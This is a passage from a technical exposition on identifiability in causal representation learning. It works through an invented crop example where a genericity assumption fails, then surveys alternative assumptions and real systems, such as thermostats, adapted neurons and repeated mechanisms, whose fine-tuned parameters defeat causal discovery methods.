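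*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) relies on the same cancellation for observed variables that arise from hidden independent noises. The derivative of the log ratio of the densities in two environments does not contain the stretching factor. For generic systems, tests of independence between these derivatives and the observed variables then reveal the causal order. Two additional environments are enough for any invertible mechanisms, provided that the environments vary each noise sufficiently.

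### Choosing φ from finite data

A4 requires only that some φ exists, whereas a test has to find one. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) split the data in two, learn a witness function h on one half, and compare the averages of h over the two samples on the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose h, a gap there cannot result from overfitting. To set the threshold, they recommend shuffling the values of h between the two samples many times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If the distributions are equal, every shuffle is as likely as the original arrangement, so the false positive rate is correct at any sample size.

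For a fixed difference between the distributions, the probability of detecting it approaches 1 as the sample grows if and only if the average of h is higher under the first distribution than under the second. How fast this happens depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. For samples of equal size, this is the gap divided by √(2(σ₀² + σ₁²)), where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of h in the two datasets. The probability of detection, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, is approximately

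1 − Φ(1.645 − √N · SNR),

where N is the total number of test points and Φ is here the distribution function of a standard normal variable. Applied to the example, with R known exactly, this formula gives the following requirements for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

| Function of R | Gap | Signal-to-noise ratio | Stations needed per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
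| R² | 1.20 | 0.13 | about 320 |
| −log R | 0.53 | 0.27 | about 77 |
| MMD witness f* | 0.47 | 0.45 | about 27 |
| 1 if R is 0.125 or 4.5, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | about 23 |

R² has the largest gap but the worst signal-to-noise ratio, because the few stations with R = 4.5 contribute 20.25 each and make its average noisy. The last function equals 1 exactly at the high stations, and no other function of R has a higher signal-to-noise ratio here. Every function below the first row establishes A4 mathematically, but the amount of data they need varies by a factor of fourteen.

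Kübler and colleagues therefore choose the function with the highest estimated signal-to-noise ratio on the training half, which leaves only part of the data for the test. In one experiment with distributions made of nine normal clusters, kernel tests that used all the data did better when a good kernel was fixed in advance. When the kernel had to be chosen from ten candidates, learning the witness on the training data generally worked better than using that data only to choose the kernel. Learned witnesses remain common. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) also uses a learned witness to detect differences and a data split to control false positives.

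No method can guarantee detection at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing m² points from p and letting q be the distribution that picks one of these points at random. A sample of m points from q has no repeated points with probability about 0.6 or more, and in that case it is indistinguishable from a sample from p. A better estimator of the MMD cannot remove this difficulty, because the error of the usual estimators shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues prove that under mild conditions no estimator has a faster rate.

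### Errors in the estimated ratio

The figures in the table assume that we know R. In practice we have an estimate R̂, so the shuffling test checks whether R̂ has the same distribution in e0 and e1, which is not quite what A4 is about.

In the earlier crop example, A4 fails, but a test based on R̂ can wrongly suggest that it holds. The experimenter moved the average temperature from one degree above the ideal to one degree below. R̂ is estimated from e0 and e2, where most temperatures are above the ideal, so it is probably less accurate below it. If so, its distribution will differ between e0 and e1, and a test with a large enough sample will detect the difference. Any estimate of R has this weakness, because an intervention on the cause tends to move the system into regions where e0 and e2 contain little data.

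*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related problem. To test whether A and B are independent given C, common methods predict A and B from C and check whether the prediction errors are related. If both predictions are slightly wrong in the same regions of C, the errors look related even when A and B are conditionally independent. Splitting the data does not solve this, because the predictions are still wrong on fresh data. If the predictions do not improve as the test sample grows, false positives become almost certain. In one simulation with 200 test points and a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent, the actual rate was well above 5 per cent for some kernels with 200 training points, but stayed under control with 1,000.

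Choosing the kernel for maximum power made the problem worse because it favoured kernels that picked up the prediction errors. A φ learned from R̂ could likewise pick up the errors in R̂. For A4, this means using much more data to estimate R than to compare its distributions.

With two hidden variables, the comparison itself needs no conditioning. The conditions suggested earlier for more variables do, because they depend on whether the distribution of a density ratio, given some of the hidden variables, changes between datasets. One of the learning methods that von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch also needs conditioning. It requires each learned variable to be independent of the environment label given that variable's causes, unless an intervention targeted the variable. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a conditional independence test keeps its false positive rate at 5 per cent for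 all continuous distributions, it cannot detect any continuous alternative more than 5 per cent of the time.

He et al. give an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus their own separate noise. A and B are independent given C, but anyone who does not know to look at that digit will find them strongly dependent. He et al. also show that a valid test with real power exists if we know the true conditional means, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating them.

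If a test finds no difference between the distributions of R, this does not establish that A4 fails, because the sample may be too small. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) instead proposes tests that assume the MMD is at least some margin θ, chosen by the researcher, and conclude that the distributions are similar only if the data contradict this. When θ is small, the version based on a normal approximation declares distributions equivalent too often, while the version based on resampling controls this error but detects equivalence less often. Such a test can show only that the two distributions of R lie within θ of each other, whereas a violation of A4 requires them to be equal.

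## A fine-tuned example worked through

A model with swapped targets can fit only if A4 fails, but *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* contains no example of a system where A4 fails. Published counterexamples in this area seem to violate some other assumption. Liang and colleagues' counterexamples, for instance, leave out an intervention or violate A3.

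A constructed system is nevertheless a good way to find out which assumptions a theorem needs. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) use one in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* to illustrate a possible failure of a published identifiability result. We can turn the crop example into such a system for A4 by giving it numbers. The numbers below are invented, and the calculations follow from them.

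### The system

Let V1 be the temperature of a field, in degrees above the ideal for the crop, and V2 the shortfall in its yield on some arbitrary scale. N(μ, 1) stands for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In e0,

V1 ~ N(−1, 1)

V2 = 1 + V1² + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1) independent of V1.

In e1, farmers heat the fields so that V1 ~ N(m, 1), and we start with m = 1. In e2, a treatment sets the shortfall at random, V2 ~ N(0, 1), regardless of temperature. As before, the analyst sees only two sensor readings per field.

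Write c = 1 + V1² for the expected shortfall at a given temperature. The two density ratios are

p̃1(v1)/p1(v1) = exp(2v1)

log R = c²/2 − c·v2.

Normal densities are positive and smooth, so A1 holds, and A2 holds by design. A3 requires the first ratio to change with v1 at every point, which it does, and the second to change with v2 at every point. The second does because the slope of log R in v2 is −c, and c is at least 1. The formula for V2 starts with a 1 because R would otherwise not depend on the shortfall at the ideal temperature. Faithfulness also holds, since the covariance of V1 and V2 in e0 is −2.

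A4 fails. Temperature enters R only through V1², which has the same distribution under N(−1, 1) as under N(1, 1), and the noise ε is the same in both datasets. R therefore has the same distribution in e0 and e1, so no φ can have different averages in the two.

### A wrong model that fits

The Darmois construction yields a spurious solution when A4 fails. The false cause is Z1 = log R. Z2 is the normal score of F(V1 | Z1), where F is the conditional distribution function in e1. That is, we rank a field by temperature among the e1 fields with the same Z1, then convert that rank to the corresponding standard normal quantile. We apply the same formula to the fields in e0 and e2.

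For example, a field one degree below the ideal with a shortfall of 2 has Z1 = −2 and Z2 ≈ −2.0. A field one degree above the ideal with the same shortfall also has Z1 = −2, but its Z2 is about 0.6.

The pair (Z1, Z2) carries the same information as (V1, V2). For any fixed Z1, Z2 increases strictly with temperature and takes every real value, so (Z1, Z2) determines V1. The shortfall is then V2 = c/2 − Z1/c. Both conversions are smooth, so the new variables produce the sensor readings through a mixing function that meets the theorem's requirements.

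To check the fit, we need the joint density of V1 and Z1 in each dataset. In e0 and e1, V2 = c + ε, so log R = −c²/2 − cε. At a given temperature, Z1 is thus normal with mean −c²/2 and variance c². Call this density k(z1 | c). The three joint densities are

e0: p1(v1) · k(z1 | c)

e1: p1(−v1) · k(z1 | c)

e2: p1(v1) · k(z1 | c) · exp(z1).

The second line uses the fact that N(1, 1) is the mirror image of N(−1, 1). The factor exp(z1) in the third line is R.

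In the wrong model, the graph is Z1 → Z2, e1 must be a perfect intervention on Z2, and e2 must be a perfect intervention on Z1.

- **e1.** The value of c is the same at v1 and −v1, so integrating over v1 gives the same density of Z1 in e0 and e1. Call it q1. By construction, Z2 in e1 is standard normal whatever the value of Z1.
- **e2.** The factor exp(z1) does not contain v1, so the distribution of Z2 given Z1 is the same as in e0. Only the density of Z1 changes, from q1(z1) to q1(z1)·exp(z1).

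The wrong model's mechanism is q2(z2 | z1) = n(z2)·exp(−2v1), where n is the standard normal density and v1 is the temperature corresponding to z1 and z2. This is a valid conditional density, though an odd-looking one. The wrong model fits all three datasets exactly, so more data of this kind cannot rule it out.

An analyst who accepted the wrong model would get the causal order backwards. Heating a field actually changes its shortfall, but changing the shortfall does not affect its temperature. In the wrong model, the treatment in e2 acts on the cause and the heating acts on the effect.

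The wrong model also has the invariances that a learning method would look for. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) shows that invariance alone is not enough to identify hidden causal variables. We could rule out the wrong model if we knew that the heating acted on the cause, but *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowing which variables an intervention targets is often infeasible in practice, for example in biology and robotics.

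### From the example to the general case

The same construction fits the data whenever A4 fails in a system with an arrow from V1 to V2. The remaining question is whether the new variables satisfy the theorem's other assumptions.

Two of these conditions, A3 and faithfulness, hold automatically for the wrong model. Its density ratios are exp(z1) and p̃1(v1)/p1(v1). The first always changes with z1. The second always changes with v1, because A3 holds for the true system, and v1 rises with z2, so A3 also holds for the wrong model. Faithfulness holds because if Z1 and Z2 were independent in e0, temperature would be a function of Z2 alone and therefore independent of R, which cannot happen when there is an arrow.

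Smoothness can fail. Suppose that R can reach 10 on very cold and very hot fields but never exceeds 5 near the ideal temperature. The temperatures of fields with R = 10 then have a gap, and the ranks jump across it. The pairs (Z1, Z2) leave out a curve in the plane, so the wrong model violates A1, which requires positive densities everywhere. Z2 must also vary smoothly with Z1, which could fail if the densities are irregular in the tails. In the crop example, log R takes every real value at every temperature, so there are no gaps.

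When R has the same range at every value of the cause and the conditional distributions are smooth, A4 is both necessary and sufficient, so no weaker assumption about the same three datasets could replace it. Even when the distributions are not smooth, the wrong model fits the data and violates only technical requirements that few analysts would want to rely on.

Liang and colleagues left open whether a known graph is enough for identification when we know the intervention targets only up to a reordering. The example shows that it is not enough for two variables with an arrow between them, since both models have the same graph and one perfect intervention on each variable, and differ only in the assignment of targets.

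A4 would also fail if the wrong model were the true one. That model's version of R would be exp(2V1), and A4 would require the distribution of temperature to differ between e0 and e2, but the distribution is the same in both.

### How narrow the exception is

When the mean temperature is μ, the average of −log R is 3 + 4μ² + μ⁴/2, which is 7.5 in e0. If m varies, the average in e1 equals 7.5 only when m is 1 or −1, and m = −1 would mean that the farmers had changed nothing. Among interventions of this form, A4 therefore fails only at m = 1.

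Near that value, however, A4 barely holds. The table gives the number of fields per dataset needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in averages, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. We assume that R is known exactly and that the averages are roughly normal.

| m | Average of −log R in e1 | Gap to e0 | Fields needed per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 19.5 | about 40 |
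| 1.1 | 8.57 | 1.07 | about 3,700 |
| 1.01 | 7.60 | 0.10 | about 380,000 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

The variance of −log R is 243 in e0 and about 300 in e1 at m = 1.1, so its value for a single field is very noisy compared with the gap. The gap is roughly 10(m − 1) near the exception at m = 1, so halving the distance to the exception quadruples the number of fields needed.

A better φ would help only a little. R depends on temperature through V1², with added noise, so no function of R can be more informative about m than V1² is. A test that compared V1² values directly would still need about 2,100 fields per dataset at m = 1.1 and about 210,000 at m = 1.01. For comparison, von Kügelgen and colleagues used 200,000 points per dataset in their simulations.

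These figures also show how well the wrong model fits when m is not exactly 1. If we recompute Z2 from the new e1, it is again standard normal and independent of Z1 in e1. The density in e2 is still exp(Z1) times the density in e0, so the distribution of Z2 given Z1 is still the same in e0 and e2. The only misfit is that Z1 has slightly different distributions in e0 and e1, which an analyst with 100,000 fields per dataset would probably not notice at m = 1.01.

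The squaring function, which von Kügelgen and colleagues use to illustrate A4, does not work here. At a given temperature the average of R² is exp(c²), and c² grows like the fourth power of temperature. The tails of a normal distribution cannot offset this growth, so the average over temperatures is infinite in both datasets for every m. A4 still holds when m is neither 1 nor −1, as −log R shows, but the integral meant to make the condition plausible does not exist. Bounded functions, such as the witness functions of a Gaussian kernel, avoid this problem.

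### Where the match comes from

One might suspect that the numbers were chosen so that positive and negative contributions happen to cancel, as the two paths from exercise to weight cancel when c = −ab. In this kind of system, that cannot happen. For any power s between 0 and 1, the average of R^s at a given temperature is

exp(−s(1 − s)c²/2).

Averaging this over temperatures for every such s gives the Laplace transform of the distribution of c² on an interval, and its values there determine the whole distribution. So if R has the same distribution in e0 and e1, c² must too.

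The argument covers every system of the form V2 = c(V1) + ε with standard normal noise, if the intervention on the effect sets V2 to N(0, 1). If c is positive and strictly increasing, so that a higher temperature always means a larger shortfall, the distribution of c(V1)² determines the distribution of temperature. A4 then holds for every intervention on V1 that changes its distribution.

With c = 1 + V1², A4 fails exactly when the intervention leaves the distribution of the distance from the ideal temperature unchanged. Heating from one degree below the ideal to one degree above does this, and so would moving each of a random half of the fields from its temperature v to −v.

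The exception therefore arises because the mechanism is the same at v and −v, and the intervention only moves fields between v and −v. It does not depend on the normal distribution of temperatures or on the particular distribution that the treatment in e2 produces. Any even mechanism fails A4 if the new distribution of the cause is the mirror image of the old one.

The centre of symmetry does not have to be zero. If V2 = 1 + bV1 + V1² + ε, with b between −2 and 2, the mechanism is symmetric about −b/2 and A4 fails at m = 1 − b. An experimenter who heats the fields until they are as far above the best temperature as they used to be below it will set m to exactly this value, for any such b, even without knowing the formula.

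## Assumptions that can replace the genericity condition

One more dataset rules out the wrong model in the crop example. Suppose that under a second treatment the shortfall follows N(1, 1) instead of N(0, 1), and we know that both treatments act on the same hidden variable, though not which one. Dividing the density of the readings under the first treatment by their density under the second leaves exp(½ − v2), because everything except the shortfall's densities cancels. In the wrong model both treatments act on Z1, so this ratio would have to be a function of Z1. But a field at the ideal temperature with a shortfall of 2.5 and a field one degree away with a shortfall of 2 both have Z1 = −2, and their ratios differ.

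The extra dataset also rules out every other model with swapped targets. In such a model, the shortfall would be a function of the false cause alone, and treating that cause would leave the distribution of temperature given shortfall unchanged. Temperature and shortfall are independent among treated fields, so they would have to be independent among untreated fields too, which contradicts the arrow between them. This argument does not use A4.

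### Two interventions on each variable

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* proves identifiability for any number of hidden variables and any smooth invertible mixing function. The theorem requires at least two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable. We must know which datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable that is. We do not need an observational dataset.

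Both interventions in a pair set their target V_i independently of its causes, so the ratio of the two densities depends only on v_i. In any candidate model, the ratio likewise depends on a single candidate variable. The earlier argument for correctly assigned targets therefore applies to every assignment, and a wrong assignment only renames the variables. The graph then follows from faithfulness.

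Replacing the genericity condition with paired interventions requires more data: 20 datasets for ten hidden variables, compared with 11 if, as conjectured, one intervention per variable is enough. We also have to know which two datasets intervene on the same variable, which is realistic when an experimenter runs the same apparatus at two settings.

The theorem also requires the ratio of the two intervened densities to have a nonzero slope at every value of v_i. Two normal distributions with different means and the same variance satisfy this condition, but N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) violate it because the slope of their ratio is zero at v_i = 0. The theorem's conclusion still holds when the slope is zero only at an isolated point, because the mixing functions are smooth, so whatever holds on both sides of the point also holds at it. The conclusion can fail if the slope is zero over a whole region.

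This condition is much easier to defend than A4 because it compares two distributions that the experimenter chose for the same variable, whereas A4 also depends on how the natural mechanism responds to an intervention on another variable.

### Known graph and known targets

If we know the graph and the target of each intervention, swapped targets cannot arise, and one perfect intervention per variable plus an observational dataset is enough. Liang and colleagues prove this under a condition they call interventional discrepancy. Let p_i be the mechanism of variable i and p̃_i its replacement. The condition is

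∂ log p̃_i/∂v_i ≠ ∂ log p_i/∂v_i almost everywhere.

The theorem's result is weaker for imperfect interventions, because each recovered variable may mix the true variable with its direct and indirect causes. In the chain V1 → V2 → V3, the third recovered variable could mix all three.

In the flat-density example mentioned earlier, a violation can affect a large share of the data. Liang and colleagues build each density from a plateau of height 1 with half a bell curve on each side. For one choice of constants, the plateau runs from 0 to 0.75 without an intervention and from 0 to 0.8 with one. Two independent variables then have a joint density of exactly 1 on the square from 0 to 0.75 in all three datasets. A wrong model can mix the variables inside the largest circle in this square, which contains 44 per cent of the data.

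The counterexample requires neither flatness nor an exact match. Suppose that a station's altitude and the age of its instrument are unrelated. One intervention moves only stations above 1,500 metres, to other sites above 1,500 metres. The other reassigns ages only among instruments more than ten years old. Below both thresholds the three datasets have the same density, so a model that wrongly mixes altitude and age there can still fit all three. The same problem arises with any other interventions limited to these ranges. Interventional discrepancy can therefore fail without fine-tuning, and the remedy is to intervene on the whole range of each variable.

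Liang and colleagues also consider interventions on several variables at once. For a block of n variables with no causes outside it, n such interventions recover the block as a whole if the changes they make to the gradient of the log density are linearly independent. Separating the variables within the block takes 2n interventions and a stronger independence condition.

### Restricted functions

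Another option is to limit the functions that a wrong model may use. If the sensor readings are weighted sums of the hidden variables, every candidate variable must also be a weighted sum of the true ones. In the crop example, the false cause c²/2 − c·v2, with c = 1 + v1², is not a function of any weighted sum of temperature and shortfall, so a linear mixing function would have excluded the wrong model even though A4 fails.

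Results of this type differ in where they put the restriction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues list several in their comparison with earlier work:

- Squires and colleagues assume that both the causal mechanisms and the mixing function are linear.
- Varıcı and colleagues allow nonlinear mechanisms but keep the mixing linear.
- Ahuja and colleagues allow nonlinear mechanisms and polynomial mixing. They need interventions that fix a variable at a constant, and a restriction on which combinations of values can occur.
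- Buchholz and colleagues allow any smooth mixing, but require linear mechanisms with normal noise.

The last assumption excludes the crop example, because the crop mechanism is curved. The first two exclude most cameras, because a pixel's brightness is not a weighted sum of object positions. Independent mechanism analysis also restricts the mixing function, but it needs no interventions because it assumes the hidden variables are independent.

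### Environments that differ in many ways

The results so far assume that each intervention changes one variable, or a chosen block of variables. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) drops this assumption for linear models with linear mixing. The environments share a graph and a mixing function, but every causal strength may differ between them. The noises must be independent, no two may have the same distribution, and at most one may be normal.

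Their genericity condition concerns how strongly each direct cause of a variable acts on it. In each environment, these strengths form a point in a space with one dimension per cause, and the points from all environments must not lie in a common hyperplane. If crop yield depends on temperature and rainfall, the space is a plane and a hyperplane is a line, so we need at least three environments whose points form a triangle.

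Jin and Syrgkanis call the condition mild because it holds with probability one if the strengths come from continuous distributions. However, it fails whenever one cause has the same effect in every environment. If the strengths for temperature and rainfall are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2) in three environments, the points lie on a line. We can then remove the arrow from rainfall by replacing yield with yield minus twice the rainfall. We would expect stable effects if mechanisms rarely change, so a prior that treats all strengths as continuous draws seems a poor description of many systems.

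When the condition holds, d environments are enough for d variables. The theorem recovers the graph exactly but leaves some variables mixed. Suppose V_i is a direct cause of V_j and of everything that V_j directly affects. We can replace V_j by V_j + t·V_i for almost any number t and adjust the strengths without adding or removing any arrows. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this surrounded-node ambiguity is unavoidable in their setting. In the weather example, temperature affects nothing else, so the condition on its effects holds trivially and we can recover temperature only up to adding an unknown multiple of altitude.

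In simulations with 5 to 10 variables, their algorithm found the exact graph for about 80 per cent of random models. The errors in the recovered variables were small, apart from the mixtures that the theory predicts.

The ambiguity also arises in nonlinear models. Jin and Syrgkanis also treat arbitrary mechanisms and mixing functions, with groups of imperfect interventions that each target one variable, and the surrounded-node ambiguity remains even with many interventions per variable. Perfect interventions remove it because they cut the link between V_j and V_i, producing a dataset in which only the unmixed V_j is independent of V_i.

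### Two extra environments for observed variables

If we observe the causal variables and only the noises are hidden, two extra environments can reveal the whole causal graph, however many variables it has. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves this for invertible mechanisms and normal noise. It assumes that the mechanisms stay the same in all environments and that each environment rescales the noises.

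Let a_j and b_j be the factors by which the first and second extra environments multiply noise j. The theorem requires that no factor equal 1, so that both environments change every noise, and that the numbers

r_j = (1 − 1/b_j²) / (1 − 1/a_j²)

be different for different noises.

The second requirement fails if every noise doubles in the first environment and triples in the second, since r_j is then 32/27 for all of them. In a linear model with two variables and normal noise, all variances and covariances then grow by a factor of 4 in the first environment and 9 in the second, so the reversed linear model fits all three datasets if its own noises also double and triple. This example shows that the r_j must differ, although Montagna remarks at one point that rescaling every noise in both environments is enough to meet the assumptions. Such proportional changes need not be a rare coincidence,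 because one influence, such as a less stable climate, could make everything more variable in the same proportion.

With more than two extra environments, the theorem divides them into two groups and requires that, for every noise, the average of 1/(factor)² in each group differ from 1. If a group consists of two environments, and a noise's variance doubles in one and falls to two thirds in the other, the condition fails because ½ and 1½ average to 1. Montagna proves that the combinations of factors that violate the condition have measure zero.

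*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* drops the assumption of normal noise. Its independence tests rely on the derivatives of the log density ratios, which must not vanish. Each variable has two of these derivatives, one for each extra environment. For every variable that has effects, the ratio of the two must also change with the noise of at least one other variable. If the noises in the linear example have mean zero, and all of them are doubled in one extra environment and tripled in the other, this ratio is constant, so the example violates the newer condition too.

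The paper proves that violations have measure zero if the model has finitely many parameters and an analytic mixing function. It also notes that every multi-environment result it discusses has some requirement of this kind, and suggests that excluding pathological cases may be unavoidable. Most of the theorems discussed here have such a requirement too, though a real system could violate some of these conditions more easily than others.

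Neither theorem on observed variables would help with two sensor readings that each mix altitude and temperature. Both require an observed cause that does not depend on the noise of its effect, and neither reading is such a cause.

| Assumption in place of A4 | Data needed | Result | Excluded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pairs of interventions (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | two perfect interventions per variable | variables and graph | paired interventions whose density ratio is flat somewhere |
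| Known graph and targets (Liang and colleagues) | observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | variables | interventions that leave part of the range unchanged |
| Linear mechanisms, normal noise (Buchholz and colleagues) | observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | variables and graph | curved mechanisms, other noise |
| Linear mechanisms and mixing (Jin and Syrgkanis) | d general environments for d variables | graph, and variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity | strengths in a hyperplane, noises with equal distributions |
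| Observed variables, invariant mechanisms (Montagna) | original data and two extra environments | graph | unchanged noises, noises that change in matching proportions |

### Identified variables and real actions

All the theorems on perfect interventions assume that each of the experimenter's actions was a perfect intervention on a single variable. If an action was not, a theorem can still single out one representation, but it may be the wrong one.

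Suppose the heaters work less well at high altitude, producing temperatures of 20 − 2A plus noise, where A is altitude in kilometres, but the analyst believes the heaters set temperature regardless of altitude. Among the heated stations, T + 2A is independent of altitude, so a model with altitude and T + 2A as its variables fits all the datasets. If the analyst knows the graph and the targets, the theorem of Liang and colleagues implies that any other model satisfying the analyst's assumptions differs from this one only by a change of scale.

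With the normally distributed altitudes and noise used earlier, T + 2A has a correlation of 0.98 with temperature, so the analyst would probably call it temperature. But T + 2A falls by only 4 units per kilometre of altitude, while temperature falls by 6 degrees.

Because the scale of a hidden variable is arbitrary, von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend reporting the strength of a causal influence, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the distribution that results from cutting the arrow. They prove that this strength is the same in all equivalent solutions. The influence of altitude has a strength of 0.22 in the true model and 0.11 in the analyst's model. Rescaling the variables cannot remove this error, because the analyst chose the wrong variable.

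A second set of heaters that really did make T independent of altitude would reveal a problem, because T + 2A would then rise with altitude among the newly heated stations. The data would still not show which set was the perfect intervention, because the first set is perfect if the second variable is T + 2A and the second set is perfect if that variable is T. We need to know how the heaters work to decide.

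## When fine-tuned mechanisms should be expected

Separate mechanisms can match for a reason, although the case for genericity conditions assumes they match only by accident. Thermostats are designed to cancel the effect of weather on indoor temperature, evolution and engineers fit mechanisms to their inputs, and many systems reuse the same mechanism. In quantum physics, classical causal models can reproduce the results of some experiments only if their parameters match exactly.

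### Regulated systems

Let O be the outdoor temperature, H the warmth that a heating system adds to a room, W the effect of open windows and other disturbances, and T the room temperature, so that

T := O + H + W.

A thermostat turns the heating up when its sensor reads below 20 degrees and down when it reads above 20, so the system settles only when the sensor reads exactly 20. If the sensor reads too high by an error E, the room temperature settles at T = 20 − E and the heating at H = 20 − E − O − W. The outdoor temperature O affects the room directly and through the heating, and these two effects cancel, so O and T are independent.

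A wrong model fits these data perfectly. In it, T and O are independent and H := T − O − W. Its graph, O → H ← T, implies the only independence in the data, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness picks this graph. The model predicts that turning the heating off in winter would leave the room at 20 degrees.

When exercise and appetite have cancelling effects on weight, a small change to one path breaks the independence. A thermostat keeps room temperature independent of outdoor temperature even when a path changes. If the owner insulates the house, outdoor temperature affects the room less, and the heating settles at a new level that cancels the new effect. The two path strengths match exactly in the static description because the thermostat adjusts the heating, whatever the strength of the outdoor effect. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum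 correlations*, mention the idea that settling into equilibrium might account for fine-tuned parameters.

Nancy Cartwright has argued that people often arrange for unwanted effects to cancel. Holly Andersen argued in 2013 that evolved systems are likely to violate faithfulness because so many of their mechanisms keep some quantity steady. The zero-volume theorems do not refute this objection, since a prior that allows for regulators gives positive probability to causal strengths that cancel.

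Andersen also pointed out that near-cancellation causes the same problem. Suppose the heating is proportional to the shortfall, with H = 99(20 − T − E). A one-degree change outdoors then changes the room temperature by 0.01 degrees, so faithfulness holds. But if outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the sensor error one of half a degree, the correlation between O and T is only about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with a hundred readings.

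Naftali Weinberger's reply treats the path strengths as variables in a larger model. A systematic match between them is then a correlation that needs its own cause, something that coordinates the strengths. On this view, the objection holds for body temperature and blood sugar, which have known regulators, but faithfulness remains a reasonable default elsewhere. The reply helps less when nobody knows whether a regulator exists, which is common in the fields that most need causal discovery.

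Zhang and Spirtes replied in 2008 that part of faithfulness is testable. When no causal graph has exactly the independences found in the data, we can detect the violation. This check fails for the thermostat, because the graph O → H ← T has exactly those independences. We would need other information, such as frequent readings. After a sudden cold front, the room cools for a while before the heating catches up, so frequent readings show a dependence that is absent once the system settles.

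### Mechanisms adapted to their inputs

A regulator matches two causal paths to each other, whereas adaptation matches a mechanism to the distribution of its cause. Two-variable methods assume that this second kind of match does not occur.

A nerve cell with a limited range of responses conveys the most information about its input if it uses every response level equally often. Its ideal response curve f is therefore the cumulative distribution function of its inputs, which is steepest where inputs are most common. Simon Laughlin found in 1981 that certain cells in the fly's eye come close to this ideal.

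Information-geometric causal inference fails for such a cell. The slope f′ equals the input density p, so the average of log f′ is ∫ p log p, which is positive unless the inputs are uniform. The method infers from a positive value that the effect is the cause, so it gives the wrong direction for every perfectly adapted cell with non-uniform inputs. The earlier example in which X has density 2x and Y = X² is a system of this type.

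Optimizing an encoder can also produce an exception to the identifiability of the post-nonlinear model. If a channel adds normal noise and the sender has limited average power, the signal carries the most information when it is normally distributed. The best encoder f₁ therefore makes f₁(X) normal, whatever the distribution of the message X. Because the noise is also normal, this is case I in Zhang and Hyvärinen's list, and a reversed post-nonlinear model fits perfectly.

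People also adapt causes to mechanisms. Suppose a crop's yield falls with the square of the distance from an ideal temperature, and a grower aims for the ideal but misses symmetrically on either side. Temperature and yield are then uncorrelated, so a method that uses only correlations would miss the effect of temperature. If growers who used to fall short of the ideal start to overshoot it by the same amount, they create the mirrored intervention that violates A4.

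One good reply is that a match harms only the methods that rely on its absence. With normal noise, for example, the fly's kind of adaptation never produces a reversible additive model, because the distribution function of a normal variable is not linear. The engineer's kind does produce one if the messages are normal, because the best encoder is then linear.

The other reply is that adaptation takes time. If an animal moves into brighter surroundings, the distribution of inputs changes at once, but the response curve changes only later. Data from shortly after the move therefore combine the old mechanism with a new cause distribution, as methods that use several environments require. Once the response curve has adapted, both parts have changed, which violates the assumption that only one differs between environments.

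### Repeated mechanisms

Theorists usually assume that no two variables in a model have the same mechanism. Rabel and Runge (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Symmetries and Causality* and call it "Unique Mechanisms". In their account, the standard theory of causal effects makes the assumption implicitly when it refers to generic mechanisms.

The assumption is false for many ordinary systems. One of Rabel and Runge's examples is a production process that repeats the same three steps. The operators plan to replace one step, have tested the replacement separately, and want to predict the state of the process after four rounds. They can make this prediction only because the replacement will behave on the line as it did in the test and the other two steps work the same way in every round.

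Rabel and Runge therefore build their theory on symmetries, which are transformations that leave a mechanism unchanged, such as a shift by three steps in this process. Without any symmetry, each observation would come from a mechanism that operated only once, so no amount of data would reveal that mechanism. They study how to predict effects in a known structure, not how to discover the structure.

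Repeated mechanisms violate algorithmic independence if the principle is read literally. The descriptions of two identical machines on a production line share all their information, so the principle would rule out the true model of the line. A sensible fix is to describe the shared design once and require independence only between different designs, but this requires knowing which mechanisms are copies.

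Copies can also make paths cancel. Many audio cables carry a signal on two wires that pick up the same interference X, and the receiver subtracts one voltage from the other. Leaving out the signal itself,

A := aX + N_A

B := aX + N_B

Y := A − B + N_Y.

The interference cancels for every value of a. If each wire's strength were drawn separately at random, this cancellation would have probability zero, yet every well-made cable of this type comes close to it.

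Zhang and Spirtes's reply works here. In the data, X and Y are independent, and so are A and B given X. A faithful graph without an arrow between X and Y would need X → A ← Y and X → B ← Y. But then Y would be a second common cause of A and B, making them dependent given X alone. No graph has exactly the observed independences, so an analyst can tell that something has cancelled.

Matching mechanisms can help identify causal direction. If two normal variables have a linear relation, the direction is usually undetermined. But suppose we know that all noises have the same variance, and that in the true model X has variance 1 and Y := bX + N, where N has variance 1. In the reversed model, Y is the cause and has variance 1 + b², while the noise of X has variance 1/(1 + b²). These variances differ unless b is zero, so the reversed model is excluded. Under the principle of independent mechanisms,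 equal noise variances would be a coincidence unless the mechanisms have a common origin.

### Bell correlations

In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. The left laboratory chooses a setting S and records an outcome A, and the right one chooses T and records B. All four variables are 0 or 1. For suitable measurements on an entangled pair, quantum theory predicts that the outcomes agree with probability of about 85 per cent, unless both settings are 1, when they disagree with that probability.

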